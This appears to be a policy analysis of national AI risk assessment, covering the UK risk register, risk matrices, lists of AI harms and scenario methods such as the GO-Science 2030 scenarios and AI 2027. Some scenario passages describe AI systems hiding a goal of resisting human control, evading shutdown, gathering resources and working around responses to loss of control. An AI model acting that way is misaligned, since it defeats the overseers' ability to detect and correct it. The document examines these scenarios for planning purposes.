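Another question was about how departments coordinate their preparations for such scenarios. In his March reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan described research at the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow people's goals. He didn't name a mechanism for coordination.

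In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) objected to the absence of AI from the acute risks. CLTR argued that AI has sudden effects as well as gradual ones, and gave worse accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation as examples. These examples don't quite justify a separate entry, since the owners of existing risks could raise those risks' scores instead. In 2025 the think tank examined whether Britain was ready for AI security incidents. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker's summary of that work for a law firm, notes the think tank's warning that major incidents become more likely as AI grows more powerful and more widely used.

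The government has since moved some way towards this view. In October 2026 it announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments normally handle, and responders would need new expertise and capabilities. Ministers are also considering how to protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control, and how to identify and report near misses. An incident that needs its own emergency response comes very close to the government's definition of an acute risk.

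AI may be missing from the register partly because the register looks no more than five years ahead. The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026) reported this view from the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, eight days before the 2026 register came out. Someone could agree with Cooper about the next decade and still leave AI out of the register.

New entries also tend to follow emergencies. The Cabinet Office based its entry on digital resilience failure on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024. Anderson (2025), in *Solar Events*, told Parliament that severe space weather entered the register in 2012 because of a different natural hazard, the Icelandic volcanic eruptions of 2010. No AI incident has yet prompted an entry in this way.

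### A score from Australia

The British method can produce a score for loss of control of AI. Australia has no national risk assessment, so 64 experts applied the method to AI threats there. They put the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10–20%, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

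That likelihood scores 4 on the British scale, the same as a new pandemic. If the impact were also catastrophic, the two risks would be in the same cell of the risk matrix.

The score depends on treating loss of control like an accident, with a five-year horizon. If officials treated it as malicious, they would look only two years ahead. They would also have to assess the AI system's intent, and researchers disagree about whether that idea makes sense. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10–20% over five years would be about 4–9% over two, which straddles scores 3 and 4. But the yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant. If AI systems keep improving, more of the risk could fall in the later years, which a two-year assessment would miss.

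### What's wrong with a risk matrix?

A place on the matrix would give planners only limited information. In the standard criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

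Both problems are easy to reproduce with the British bands. The four risks below are invented, and for simplicity their impact scores depend only on deaths.

| Risk | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2,000 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 1% | 20 million | 5 | 200,000 |
| C | 1.1% | 210 | 4 | 2.3 |
| D | 4.9% | 190 | 3 | 9.3 |

A and B share a cell, although B has 10,000 times as many expected deaths. (A 1% likelihood is on the border between two bands, but both risks would go on the same side.) The highest impact band starts just above 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, so a terrible industrial accident could get the same score as an event that killed more than a quarter of the British population.

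C and D come out in the wrong order. D has four times as many expected deaths, but C ranks as worse because both have a likelihood score of 3 and C has the higher impact score. Wide bands can cause this even if none is open-ended. Among risks that score 3 for both likelihood and impact, expected deaths can vary from about 0.4 to 10.

Cox found that matrices perform worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more likely events are less severe. He argued that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because choosing at random could lead to better decisions. Many national risks roughly follow this pattern. For example, small floods are more likely than extreme ones.

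The British matrix avoids some of this problem because its likelihood bands get wider as the probabilities rise. It places a 0.1% risk and a 19% risk three bands apart, whereas five equal bands of 20 percentage points would put both in the same band.

Defenders of the matrix can also say that Cox asks too much of it. The UK Government describes the five-point scale as a tool for visualising risks, and the matrix as a way to compare them and inform planning. The matrix lets a council officer see strikes, wildfires and pandemics on one page. Officials can also use it to decide which risks need a closer look before they turn to the full scenarios. On this view, it doesn't matter much that A and B share a cell, because both would get that closer look.

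In Britain, a top score does lead to government planning. The UK Government (2025) reported that the Cabinet Office had worked with the relevant departments to write an operational plan for every catastrophic risk, and that it co-chaired boards overseeing some of these risks.

This defence is reasonable for risks such as rail accidents, where the possible harm has a fairly clear upper limit. It is less convincing for the most extreme AI scenarios. Once A and B are both in the top band, officials need another way to decide whether B deserves more effort. Triage also can't help with a risk that isn't on the matrix.

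### What reviewers wanted and what changed

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning came to similar conclusions about the British system as a whole in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The committee heard 85 witnesses, took evidence on AI among other risks, and read a restricted version of the classified assessment. It found that the process was biased against unlikely but severe risks and failed to account for long-term risks or ones that trigger others. It thought that scoring likelihood and impact might be misleading and create "a false sense of confidence". It wanted the government to spend less effort on forecasting separate events and more on general resilience.

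The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method for the Cabinet Office and published its lessons in *Building Resilience* (2023). It recommended a range of scenarios for each risk, a longer time horizon and more attention to how risks interact. It also recommended basing decisions more on impact and preparedness, and less on likelihood.

The government has made several of these changes. It extended the horizon for accidents and natural hazards, and it published 89 risks in 2023, up from 38 in 2020. Departments add further scenarios where the impacts or the plans would differ substantially. Officials can now update an assessment whenever the evidence changes, instead of waiting for a new edition. By mid-2025 the government had set up five expert groups to challenge the assessments, with three more to come. It had also promised a review of the method and begun work with the Academy on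 a pilot that considers the country's response capabilities alongside the impact of each scenario.

Continuous updating should help with AI, because a cyber risk owner can respond to a new model within months. But in 2026 officials still scored worst cases for likelihood and impact in five bands, and still looked only two years ahead for malicious uses of AI. The longer horizon for other risks also has a limited effect on the bias against rare events. A hazard with a 1% chance over two years has a chance of about 2.5% over five, which raises its score by one band at most.

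### The United States and Ireland

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess risks that could seriously set back human civilisation or cause extinction. The assessment must look 30 years ahead, compared with five years for the British register.

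RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. The researchers couldn't treat AI as entirely separate from the others, because it could worsen hazards such as nuclear war and pandemics as well as do harm directly. They also had much less evidence about AI than about asteroids, since astronomers can use craters and surveys of the sky to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

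Besides an assessment, the Act calls for a strategy to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and for an exercise to test it. In March 2025 President Trump separately ordered officials to develop a National Risk Register within 240 days, covering natural and malicious risks to infrastructure. In May 2026 two non-profits, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), offered policymakers their own framework in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*. They treat cyberattacks, fake media and the spread of weapons of mass destruction as existing risks that AI makes worse, much as British officials do, but they also warn of new risks.

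American intelligence agencies gave AI a larger place in their annual threat assessment in March 2026. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the assessment covered AI in combat and economic competition but left out disinformation. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads the document mainly as an account of rivalry with China, in which AI, quantum computing and advanced chips are sources of national power. This concern differs from RAND's, since an intelligence analyst may want to know which country will gain most from AI, while an emergency planner needs to know what could fail and who would be hurt.

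The *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, covers a much narrower subject, the cyber security risks of deploying AI models in public bodies. At that scale, an assessor can find out which model an office uses, what data and systems the model can reach, and who is responsible for it. Staff can also record the model's failures and build up the kind of history that national assessors lack for AI as a whole.

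## Can the harms of a new technology be listed in advance?

An office that uses one AI model can base its list of risks on the failures its staff record, but anyone who assesses AI as a whole has to name many of the harms before they happen. *Enumeration* is the attempt to list possible harms completely enough to plan from. Researchers have published dozens of such lists for AI, nearly all since 2020, and a typical one omits most of the harms found across the others.

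### How researchers compile a list

The AI Risk Repository is a public database that collects these lists. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the database. By the March 2026 version of their paper, it held 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

In April 2024 the team searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for English-language papers that mentioned AI, risks or harms, and some kind of framework or review. They also followed citations and asked experts, which brought the total to 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these by title and abstract, using software that learned from their choices to show them the papers most likely to be relevant first. One condition for stopping was that the last 50 papers had all been irrelevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, and have since added 31 that experts recommended. They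 left out documents about a single industry or a single kind of risk, so a list of hazards in medical diagnosis wouldn't qualify.

Five researchers copied out the risks as the original authors had presented them. Two documents that both warn about leaked personal data produce two entries, so some of the 1,725 entries describe the same danger. The same word can also describe different dangers. "Privacy" might refer to a model that reveals its training data or to government surveillance.

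To sort the entries, the team started with Weidinger and colleagues' classification of language-model risks and changed it whenever entries didn't fit. Most of these entries concerned failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance. After several rounds of changes, the team had seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. A second classification records the cause of each risk. Entries from existing lists name AI systems as the cause about as often (42%) as people (38%). Most entries (62%) describe risks that arise after a system's release, and only 13% describe risks that arise before it.

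The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and coverage ranges from 1 to 20. Only 7% of frameworks mention risks from interactions between AI systems, and only two documents discuss the welfare of AI systems. The average share has hardly changed since the first version, which had 23 subdomains. According to *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024), the average framework then covered 34% of them, and nearly a quarter of frameworks covered less than 20%.

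These figures probably make the lists look less complete than they are. The team put each entry in its most relevant subdomain, even if it touched several, so a framework with five broad entries could be counted as covering five subdomains at most. One person coded each entry, and nobody outside the team has tested whether other coders would make the same choices. Thirteen of the documents were also limited to large language models, so their authors had no reason to discuss robots. Still, a company that used one framework as its checklist would probably miss whole categories of risk that other researchers had already described.

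### Expert panels and incident records

A panel of experts can also choose the list. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society. The eight risks it discusses within these categories correspond roughly to the repository's domains as follows.

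| Domain in the AI Risk Repository | Subdomains | Closest risks in the 2026 safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | None |
| Privacy and security | 2 | None |
| Misinformation | 2 | Reliability, in part |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Criminal use of AI-generated content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Loss of human autonomy |
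| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Effects on the labour market |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Reliability; loss of control |

The gaps in the right-hand column are deliberate. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations panel. Bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, were still unsolved problems in 2026. The eight risks are therefore not a complete list, and a risk's absence doesn't mean it has gone away.

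Incident records depend less on what experts can imagine. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes two classifications that researchers built from real cases, one from 499 reported incidents involving generative AI and the other from 135 involving chatbots. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool the repository's staff have since made, which shows listed risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. Comparing the incidents with the listed risks can reveal harms that the lists omit.

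A listed risk with no recorded incidents is harder to interpret, because the harm may not have happened yet or may have gone unreported. Slow harms are easy to miss. A newspaper can report that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, but a job that an employer never advertised has no date and no identifiable victim. Incident records also can't show that a risk is missing from the list until someone has been harmed, which is too late for the risks that worry people most.

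### The argument that enumeration is impossible

Some of the omissions come from carelessness or a narrow brief, and better research could fix them. A stronger objection is that no amount of research would be enough for a general-purpose technology. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can put a general-purpose model to an unlimited range of uses.
2. Some of a model's abilities are unknown until they appear.
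3. Many harms depend on how people and institutions respond to the technology.
4. Therefore, no list drawn up in advance can contain all the harms.

The claim about uses is true, and this creates a practical problem. Safety assessors normally begin by stating what a product is for. The maker of an insulin pump can then work through the ways it might deliver the wrong dose. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones, which, like the pump, have a more specific purpose.

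But a technology with unlimited uses may still cause only a limited range of harms. A criminal can use a language model to defraud pensioners, tenants or payroll clerks in any of a hundred languages, and the harm in every case is theft. Between August 2024 and December 2025, the repository grew from about 770 entries to over 1,700, while the number of subdomains rose by only one. This is weak evidence that the range of harms is limited, because almost any new failure would fit a category as broad as "lack of capability or robustness".

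There is good evidence that AI models can have unknown abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before release are a poor guide to what a model will do in use. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing could miss a dangerous ability.

Campos and colleagues describe a case in which an unexpected advance left a list of risks incomplete. Assessors had worried that a model might help someone make a biological weapon by using knowledge from its training. Developers then built models that could take in very long inputs, so a user could supply knowledge in the conversation that the model hadn't learned in training. The list already included biological weapons, but not this route to them. The omission would have mattered little to an official who stockpiles medicines, but a developer who relied on keeping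 dangerous material out of the training data would have lost a safeguard.

New abilities therefore leave a list of causes more incomplete than a list of harms. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why causes are hard to list. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, and combine the failure rates of the parts. A neural network doesn't divide into parts like these, and it may reach its objective in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

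The most serious difficulty is that a technology's harms depend on society, a problem much older than AI. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the example of dams and levees. These make floods rarer, but people feel safe and build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss can end up higher than before. An engineer who listed every way a levee could fail would have missed this, because the levee was working. Some harms from AI can also occur without a malfunction. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of users show more loneliness and less contact with other people.

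Harms can also combine. The repository's 24 subdomains form 276 possible pairs and 2,024 groups of three. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database doesn't capture interactions. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Listing the five failures separately wouldn't have shown that one fire could cause them all.

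Some social responses do recur, however. People tend to trust protection too much, whether it is a levee or a machine that is usually right. The repository already lists "overreliance", though assessors can't list every form it will take.

The harms of a new technology therefore can't all be listed in advance, but the same is true of floods. A planner only needs a list complete enough that adding the missing harms wouldn't change the plan. How complete that is depends on whether the planner wants to prevent a harm or cope with it.

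### Listing what could be damaged

Planners can prepare to cope with harms even if they cannot list them in advance. They can list the things people depend on, such as water, power, hospitals and payments, and prepare for the loss of each one, whatever the cause. The Cabinet Office notes that if the water supply fails, hospitals and care homes might need tankers or bottled water. A town that has arranged tankers is better prepared for an AI-assisted attack that cuts off its water, even if nobody foresaw that kind of attack. The same reasoning supports leaving AI out of the British register.

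This second kind of list is shorter and changes more slowly, but it can be wrong too. Water was already on the list, but in 2026 the Cabinet Office raised the impact of a water infrastructure failure to catastrophic, after further analysis showed that officials had greatly underestimated its effects on essential services. AI could cause the same mistake, because when many organisations rely on a model, they need to plan for losing it.

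People also have to decide what counts as harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts on the 24 subdomains, using a scale that covered ten areas of harm. None of the ten directly included harm to animals or to AI systems, although AI welfare was one of the risks. The researchers told respondents to adapt the scale's column on human and civil rights, and several found this difficult.

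The reply is weakest on prevention. Tankers don't stop an attack, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how it could cause harm. Some losses also don't resemble a supply failure. If people gradually stop making decisions for themselves, there is no single moment when the failure occurs.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to combine the two kinds of list. Their assessors start with both the AI system's features, including its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can access, and the parts of society it could affect. They then trace possible paths from the system to those parts of society and write down their assumptions. This should reveal hazards missing from a list of familiar worries. The researchers don't claim to find everything, and they recommend leaving a margin for unforeseen risks.

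### Why people don't notice what is missing

That margin is hard to choose because people are poor at judging how much a list leaves out. The classic evidence is a 1978 experiment, reprinted in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012). College students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

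Two other groups saw shorter diagrams, each missing three of the six branches. If they had noticed the omissions, they would have put the missing causes under "all other problems". The researchers used the answers of the 93 students who saw the full diagram to work out how large that branch should have been. They repeated the test with mechanics who had an average of about 15 years' experience, 13 of whom saw the full diagram and 16 a shorter one.

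| Group | Missing branches | "All other problems" should have been | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students in the first row saw a list with branches worth 39 percentage points removed, but they moved only about 6 of those points to "all other problems". They gave most of the rest to the causes they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. They did this even though the instructions warned that the categories were probably incomplete, which suggests that a disclaimer at the top of a risk list won't help much.

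Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students with the same diagram moved about 16%. But the groups of mechanics were small, and even the mechanics estimated "all other problems" at half its proper size, though they dealt with the subject every working day.

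In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all, so a short list of AI risks might make AI look safer. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when the diagram split it in two. Experts might therefore give economic harms more total weight if a questionnaire divides them into six subdomains than if it lists them once.

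The explanation seems to be mostly that people don't remember the missing causes. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested whether people trusted the diagram too much, were unsure which branch a cause belonged to, or failed to think of the missing causes. They found that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about the branches sometimes added to it. This supports the advice from Campos and colleagues that developers should check the published lists and also let testers look for dangers without predefined categories.

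### Estimating what a list has missed

Statisticians have a way to estimate what a sample has missed without relying on anyone's imagination. The mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague at Bletchley Park. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

*chance of something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total observations*

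Suppose a company sorts 200 incident reports about its AI system into 14 types, and six of the types appear only once. Dividing 6 by 200 gives an estimated chance of about 3% that the next report will be of a new type.

This works because any of the 200 reports can be treated as the next one to arrive after the other 199. Six of them were the only report of their type, so their types would be missing from the other 199. The next report should therefore be of a new type about six times in 200.

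The estimate covers only how often new types will turn up, not how harmful they will be, so a 3% chance of something new could mean a minor bug or a disaster. It also assumes that the observations are independent and that the source stays the same. If the company replaces its model, the old reports may be a poor guide to the new one.

Published risk lists break the assumption of independence because their authors read one another's work. Five teams working separately might each list eight harms. If ten of the 40 entries are harms that only one team listed, the estimate is 25%. If five more teams then each copy a different one of these lists, there are 80 entries and every harm appears at least twice. The estimate falls to zero and the lists look complete, even though nobody has discovered anything.

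Inconsistent language causes the opposite error. If two teams describe the same harm in different words, a reader may count it as two harms that each appear once, which makes the estimate too high.

The AI Risk Repository has both problems. Thirteen of its first 43 documents were found by following citations, and several of the classifications it included were closely related. It excluded papers that merely repeated an existing framework, but a paper can borrow most of its list from another and still propose a new framework. Applying the formula to the 24 subdomains would give zero or close to it, since even AI welfare appears in two documents. That figure would be meaningless because the subdomains were adjusted until the entries fitted. A better test would be to have teams who hadn't read the literature write their own lists, and then count the harms that only one team named.

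### A reserved place for the unknown

Planners can also list a risk before its specific cause is known. The Cabinet Office included "Disease X" in the 2026 register, using the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. It rated the likelihood at 5–25% and the impact as catastrophic, and assumed that up to half the population would develop symptoms.

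"All other problems" was also a placeholder for unnamed causes, and people gave it far too little weight. They could estimate its size only from what was left after the named causes. Officials know a good deal about pandemics in general, so they don't have to estimate the risk from Disease X this way.

The chance of a pandemic can be estimated from past ones. Five respiratory pandemics have begun since 1900, in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2019. If that rate continues, the chance of at least one in a five-year period is about 18%. Counting only the two deadliest, those of 1918 and 2019, gives about 8%. Both figures fall within the official band, though officials may have used a different method. The past pandemics are an imperfect match for Disease X, since four of the five were influenza, which was already a known kind of virus by the later outbreaks.

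Different pathogens also cause many of the same problems. Many people fall ill, staff are absent, and health and care services face heavy demand for several years. Planning can start from one number, the share of people who develop symptoms, though the Cabinet Office accepts that the true figure could be higher or lower. Some preparations work for almost any pathogen. Firms can plan for long staff absences, and charities can prepare to help with a vaccination programme before anyone knows what the vaccine will be.

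Disease X is therefore an unknown member of a familiar class. There would be much less basis for an entry on an unspecified AI disaster, because the class would include a failed power grid, a wave of fraud and an engineered epidemic. These have no common history or measure of size, and plans for one would be of little use for another.

A narrower entry could come closer. It could cover an AI model that many firms and public bodies rely on, and that fails or starts to behave harmfully in all of them at once. Officials could define the scenario by the share of services affected and the number of days before they recover. Hospitals and banks could then practise working without the model, which would help whether the cause was a faulty update, an attack or the model's own behaviour. The global IT outage of July 2024 is a partial precedent for the disruption, but any estimate of the likelihood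 would still depend mostly on judgement.

Loss of control fits the pattern less well, since practice in working without a model wouldn't end the incident. Unlike a virus, an AI system capable of escaping control might also be able to detect the response and work around it. Officials could reserve an entry for loss of control now, but they would have no past cases to score it from and few tested countermeasures to include. At first, the entry would mainly help by making one department responsible for finding more countermeasures.

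## How are scenarios of AI's future built, and what can they show?

Even when officials can't list or score every harm from AI, they can describe several ways the next few years might go and ask how their plans would fare in each. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has written two sets of scenarios for this purpose. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the first set, which officials produced quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The second set came out in June 2026.

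### How 32 combinations became five stories

The 2023 team began by looking for *critical uncertainties*, factors that are both highly important to the future of AI and very uncertain. Important but predictable factors belong in every scenario, and planners can ignore uncertain ones that make little difference. The team settled on five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

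For each of the five uncertainties, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. These outcomes can be combined in 32 ways, far too many to write up.

To cut the number down, the team used *morphological analysis*, which means listing every combination of outcomes on several axes and striking out the inconsistent ones. Analysts can compare outcomes two at a time, checking 40 pairs here, instead of judging each of the 32 futures whole. Each pair they reject rules out the eight futures that contain it, as would happen if they decided that very weak AI couldn't coexist with very heavy use.

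Thirteen combinations remained. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, so being selected doesn't indicate that a scenario is likely. The team wrote a narrative for each. More than 70 experts took part in the project.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), shows in more detail how scenario builders rule out implausible futures. CFG's researchers started with 25 factors, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. They rejected any combination with an escalating AI race between the United States and China but without AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because they thought governments wouldn't race without that incentive. This removed 128 combinations.

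CFG's researchers also dropped some futures that they considered quite possible. One had powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but no large-scale misuse of them. They left it out because misuse is more relevant to policy and they wanted a manageable number of scenarios. A future's absence therefore doesn't mean that they found it implausible.

### The 2026 scenarios and their harms

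For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept the method but made job losses a sixth uncertainty, because the old list had combined how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The ends of the scale are the plausible extremes for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than 2026 systems.

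| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The narrative of "Take-Off" follows from its row of scores. A 5 for capability means AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task. It reaches this level by automating AI research, which speeds up further progress. A 1 for cooperation means an arms race, which the scenario compares to the Cold War. Under that pressure, governments and companies dismiss safety concerns (security 1) and put AI in charge of critical systems (adoption 4). A partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls the best models, and the public gets them about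 six months late (access 2). Employers replace large numbers of people, only half of whom find new work (job losses 5).

The scores limit what a scenario can describe but don't fully determine it. In this scenario, which has a security score of 1, the leading system picked up a goal during training of resisting human control, and it hides this so well that incidents look isolated and repairs seem to work. The same score could equally fit a world in which AI systems malfunction constantly and everyone knows it. Better incident reporting would help an official deal with visible malfunctions, but it would help much less against a system that conceals what it's doing.

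The other four scenarios describe less severe harms, though some are still serious. In "Slow Burn", defenders mostly keep up with attackers, but fake media still damages trust in elections, AI agents delete people's documents by mistake, and many young people depend on AI companions for friendship.

"Open Frontier" has the same capability score but much worse security. Anyone can download strong models and remove their safeguards, and attackers gain an advantage over defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, evade shutdown and cause outages. The scenario is useful to planners because it describes loss of control without superhuman AI, a possibility that people who expect slow progress to keep them safe may not have considered.

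"Augmented Growth" is the most favourable of the five scenarios, with an economic boom and stable unemployment, but countries agree on safety standards only after dangerous incidents push them to. Many workers become so dependent on AI that they struggle when it fails. In "Transformation Economy", AI systems generally do what their operators want, and the main harm is economic. Unemployment rises to recession levels, profits go overseas, and the British government has to pay for more welfare out of lower tax revenues.

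Two careful teams can disagree about which combinations are consistent. "Open Frontier" combines intense rivalry between the United States and China with AI that helps with AI research but can't fully automate it. CFG ruled out a similar combination, though it defined the rivalry more narrowly, as huge government projects on both sides. Calling a combination "inconsistent" or "implausible" depends a good deal on judgement about how governments behave.

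### Grids and levels of cooperation

Business planners often use a simpler method. They choose the two uncertainties they consider most important, draw them as crossing axes and write one scenario for each quadrant. If the axes were the pace of capability growth and the level of security, the four scenarios would be slow and secure, slow and insecure, fast and secure, and fast and insecure.

A two-by-two grid gives four futures, few enough for a manager to remember without notes, and its authors have to fill every corner. The 2026 British set has no scenario that is both fast and secure, since its only scenario with top capability also has the lowest security. The 2023 set had two scenarios that scored 5 for capability, one with a safety score of 1 and the other, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", with a 4. Someone who reads only the newer set might conclude that extremely capable AI is bound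 to escape control, which the office doesn't argue. The grid's drawback is that jobs, access and cooperation have no axis, so its authors must add them to each quadrant separately.

The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* (2024) has four scenarios that run to 2050, and arranges them along one line, from weak to strong joint action between governments, business and civil society. Each also features one major risk:

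| Scenario | Joint action | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Collapsing | Natural hazards |
| Status Quo | Unchanged | Disinformation |
| Progress | Improved | A new pandemic |
| Breakthrough | Strong | A cybersecurity breakdown |

The four narratives were built from standard patterns of change and survey answers about which risks cause others, and the results were then run through a computer model of the world's countries. AI appears mostly as something countries use and isn't the main risk in any of the narratives, although respondents had placed it among 11 risks that are both important and poorly prepared for. In "Breakdown", countries that can monitor the environment with satellites and AI protect their own people and gain power over the rest.

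These scenarios illustrate well why cooperation might matter, but they are weak evidence that it does, because the type of disaster changes along with the level of cooperation. In "Breakdown" the ice shelves collapse and flood coastal cities, while in "Breakthrough" a global digital failure is over within hours. A fairer comparison would put the same disaster into all four worlds. Even then, the scenario writers would decide how much cooperation helps, so the results would show what they believe.

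### One story with dates

*AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tells a single story month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI, and in January 2027 a new model triples the pace. Over the rest of that year, AI overtakes people at every task. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

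The AI 2027 team wrote its scenario one period at a time, asking what would follow from the last, then threw away the finished draft and did it again. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Kahn denied that his scenarios were predictions, but AI 2027 aims for "predictive accuracy". The team accepted that it was describing only one of many possible futures, but thought that concrete claims would let people check later who had been right.

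*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace described in AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. "Slow Burn" can't be graded this way because GO-Science never said it would happen.

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* to mean that its authors were confident about 2027. It was their *modal* (most likely) year, but their *median* dates, by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were later. For example, if a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029, 2030 and 2031, and 35% to later years or never, the most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about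 four in five possible futures would be slower.

The forecast dates then moved later before moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records the changes up to January 2026. Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 nine months later. By April, coding agents were improving faster than the group had expected, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

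The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. From this they calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of their story. The estimate is loose, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The group also extrapolated several other trends, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

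This raises a problem for the British scenarios too. In "Take-Off", published five months earlier, AI doesn't overtake experts until 2029. The office designed its five scenarios to stretch officials' thinking, but none is as fast as the future this group considers about as likely as not. Officials could fix that by giving "Take-Off" an earlier date. They would then have to ask which of their plans depend on having until 2029.

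### Why detail makes a story less probable

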